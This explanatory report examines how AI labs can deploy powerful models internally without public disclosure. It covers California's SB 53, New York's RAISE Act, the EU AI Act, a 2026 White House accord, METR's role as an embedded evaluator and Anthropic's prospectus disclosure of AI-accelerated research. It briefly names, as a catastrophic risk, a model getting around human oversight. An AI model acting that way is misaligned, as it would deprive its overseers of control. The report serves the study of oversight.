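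| US securities law | Applies to companies that sell shares to the public | Investors | Whatever investors are told |

SB 53 comes closest to counting internal deployment. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the law covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with large revenues. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

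California exempts the summaries from its public records law, so a journalist can't get them through a records request. The state requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others. A lab could therefore use a model internally for a year and comply with the law, while the public saw only a general description of the lab's precautions.

Companies may also redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets. The law firm ZwillGen advised that legal teams will have to decide which parts of their protocols or test results they can safely withhold. The law requires companies to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, so readers at least learn that something is missing. Companies must also keep the original for five years.

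Enforcement is weaker than the list of duties suggests. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argued that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. For a model that only a lab's staff can use, the state would depend largely on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

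According to METR (2026), New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A faster deadline helps officials respond to an accident, but it doesn't help them learn about a powerful model that has so far behaved well.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice is one optional way to comply. OpenAI signed the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Meta declined, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the act. Signatories report a model's risks to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The act's recitals exclude some models used purely for internal processes, so a lab that never sold its best model might argue that it did not have to report on it.

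These rules all emphasize publishing safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on the practice, even though the US federal government has actively opposed state regulation. A framework describes how a lab plans to behave when a model becomes dangerous. It needn't include how close the lab's current models are to that point, which anyone assessing hidden capability would want to know.

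The White House accord provides for more oversight inside companies but less outside them. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The first layer applies before release, so in principle it covers hidden models.

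But the reports go only to the company's board, which may restrain managers who hide a dangerous model from it but has little reason to object if they hide a profitable one from everyone else. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Such a board could have given someone outside the companies a reason to read the reports.

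### Evaluators who work inside the lab

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. He committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals, and in November he wrote that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

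Access to the training process matters most. An outsider who tests only the models a lab hands over has to trust that there are no others. Someone who sits with the engineers, sees what the computers are running and hears what staff complain about is much harder to fool.

Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf, one of his critics, objected that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. Without that requirement and the threat of fines, Karpf expected the relationship to be closer to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, he argued, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

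In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No". METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. It turns down cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. Its recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges also thought METR's roughly 35 employees were far too few to watch a company with thousands.

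Money could fix the shortage of staff, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But funding would not solve the more basic problem Gyges identified, that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges suggested that the company could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers.

METR's conduct so far counts against the claim that it only makes labs look accountable. It published the finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's acceleration, and it told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. A captured evaluator would have found it easier to leave both out. But Anthropic stopped METR from examining how the company divided its computing power, and METR had no way to insist. An evaluator in that position can embarrass a lab only over what the lab lets it see.

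Anthropic has proposed laws that would answer some of these objections. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. False statements would carry civil penalties. Lawmakers would have to decide whether free use of a lab's models is a financial tie.

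A legal duty would also protect labs that open up from competitors that don't. A lab with embedded evaluators now risks embarrassment that its rivals avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus as a promise to keep the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow its progress only if the whole industry does. The public would learn more if these evaluators could publish the date, approximate capability and main use of every important internal model. Amodei includes reporting incidents in their role, but does not say how much of this other information they could share outside the lab.

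### What Anthropic told its investors

Securities law produced one of the most informative disclosures of 2026, though nobody designed it for AI safety. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement about something important or misleads them by leaving out a fact. Keeping quiet can therefore cost a company money, which is roughly the opposite of the incentive the effect-based criterion creates.

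*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. The November 10 version disclosed that Anthropic had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and dropped a sentence saying that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

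The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to produce even more acceleration. Anthropic relied on a provision that also counts a doubling the company expects but hasn't yet observed.

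In a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 dated a day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements could be true, since one was about a single model and the other was about the overall direction of Anthropic's research. But someone who read only the system card, the document written for people who care about safety, could easily have missed the bigger news. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

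Counting expected progress is a sensible way to avoid reacting too late, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened, but it makes the judgement harder to check. The filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. No regulator had tested the claim either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

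The filing is a good example of evidence that shows a capability without revealing the know-how behind it. Rivals learned that Anthropic expected AI to speed up its research dramatically, but not how to do the same. They could still find this alarming. Mowshowitz took the October version to mean that Anthropic's core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. An investor may therefore have seen meeting the threshold as good news.

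That limits how far anyone can rely on securities law for openness. The law makes companies disclose what matters to shareholders, which may not be what matters for safety. A lab that stays private has no prospectus to amend, and one owned by a huge conglomerate could argue that an internal safety threshold is too minor to affect the parent company's shares.
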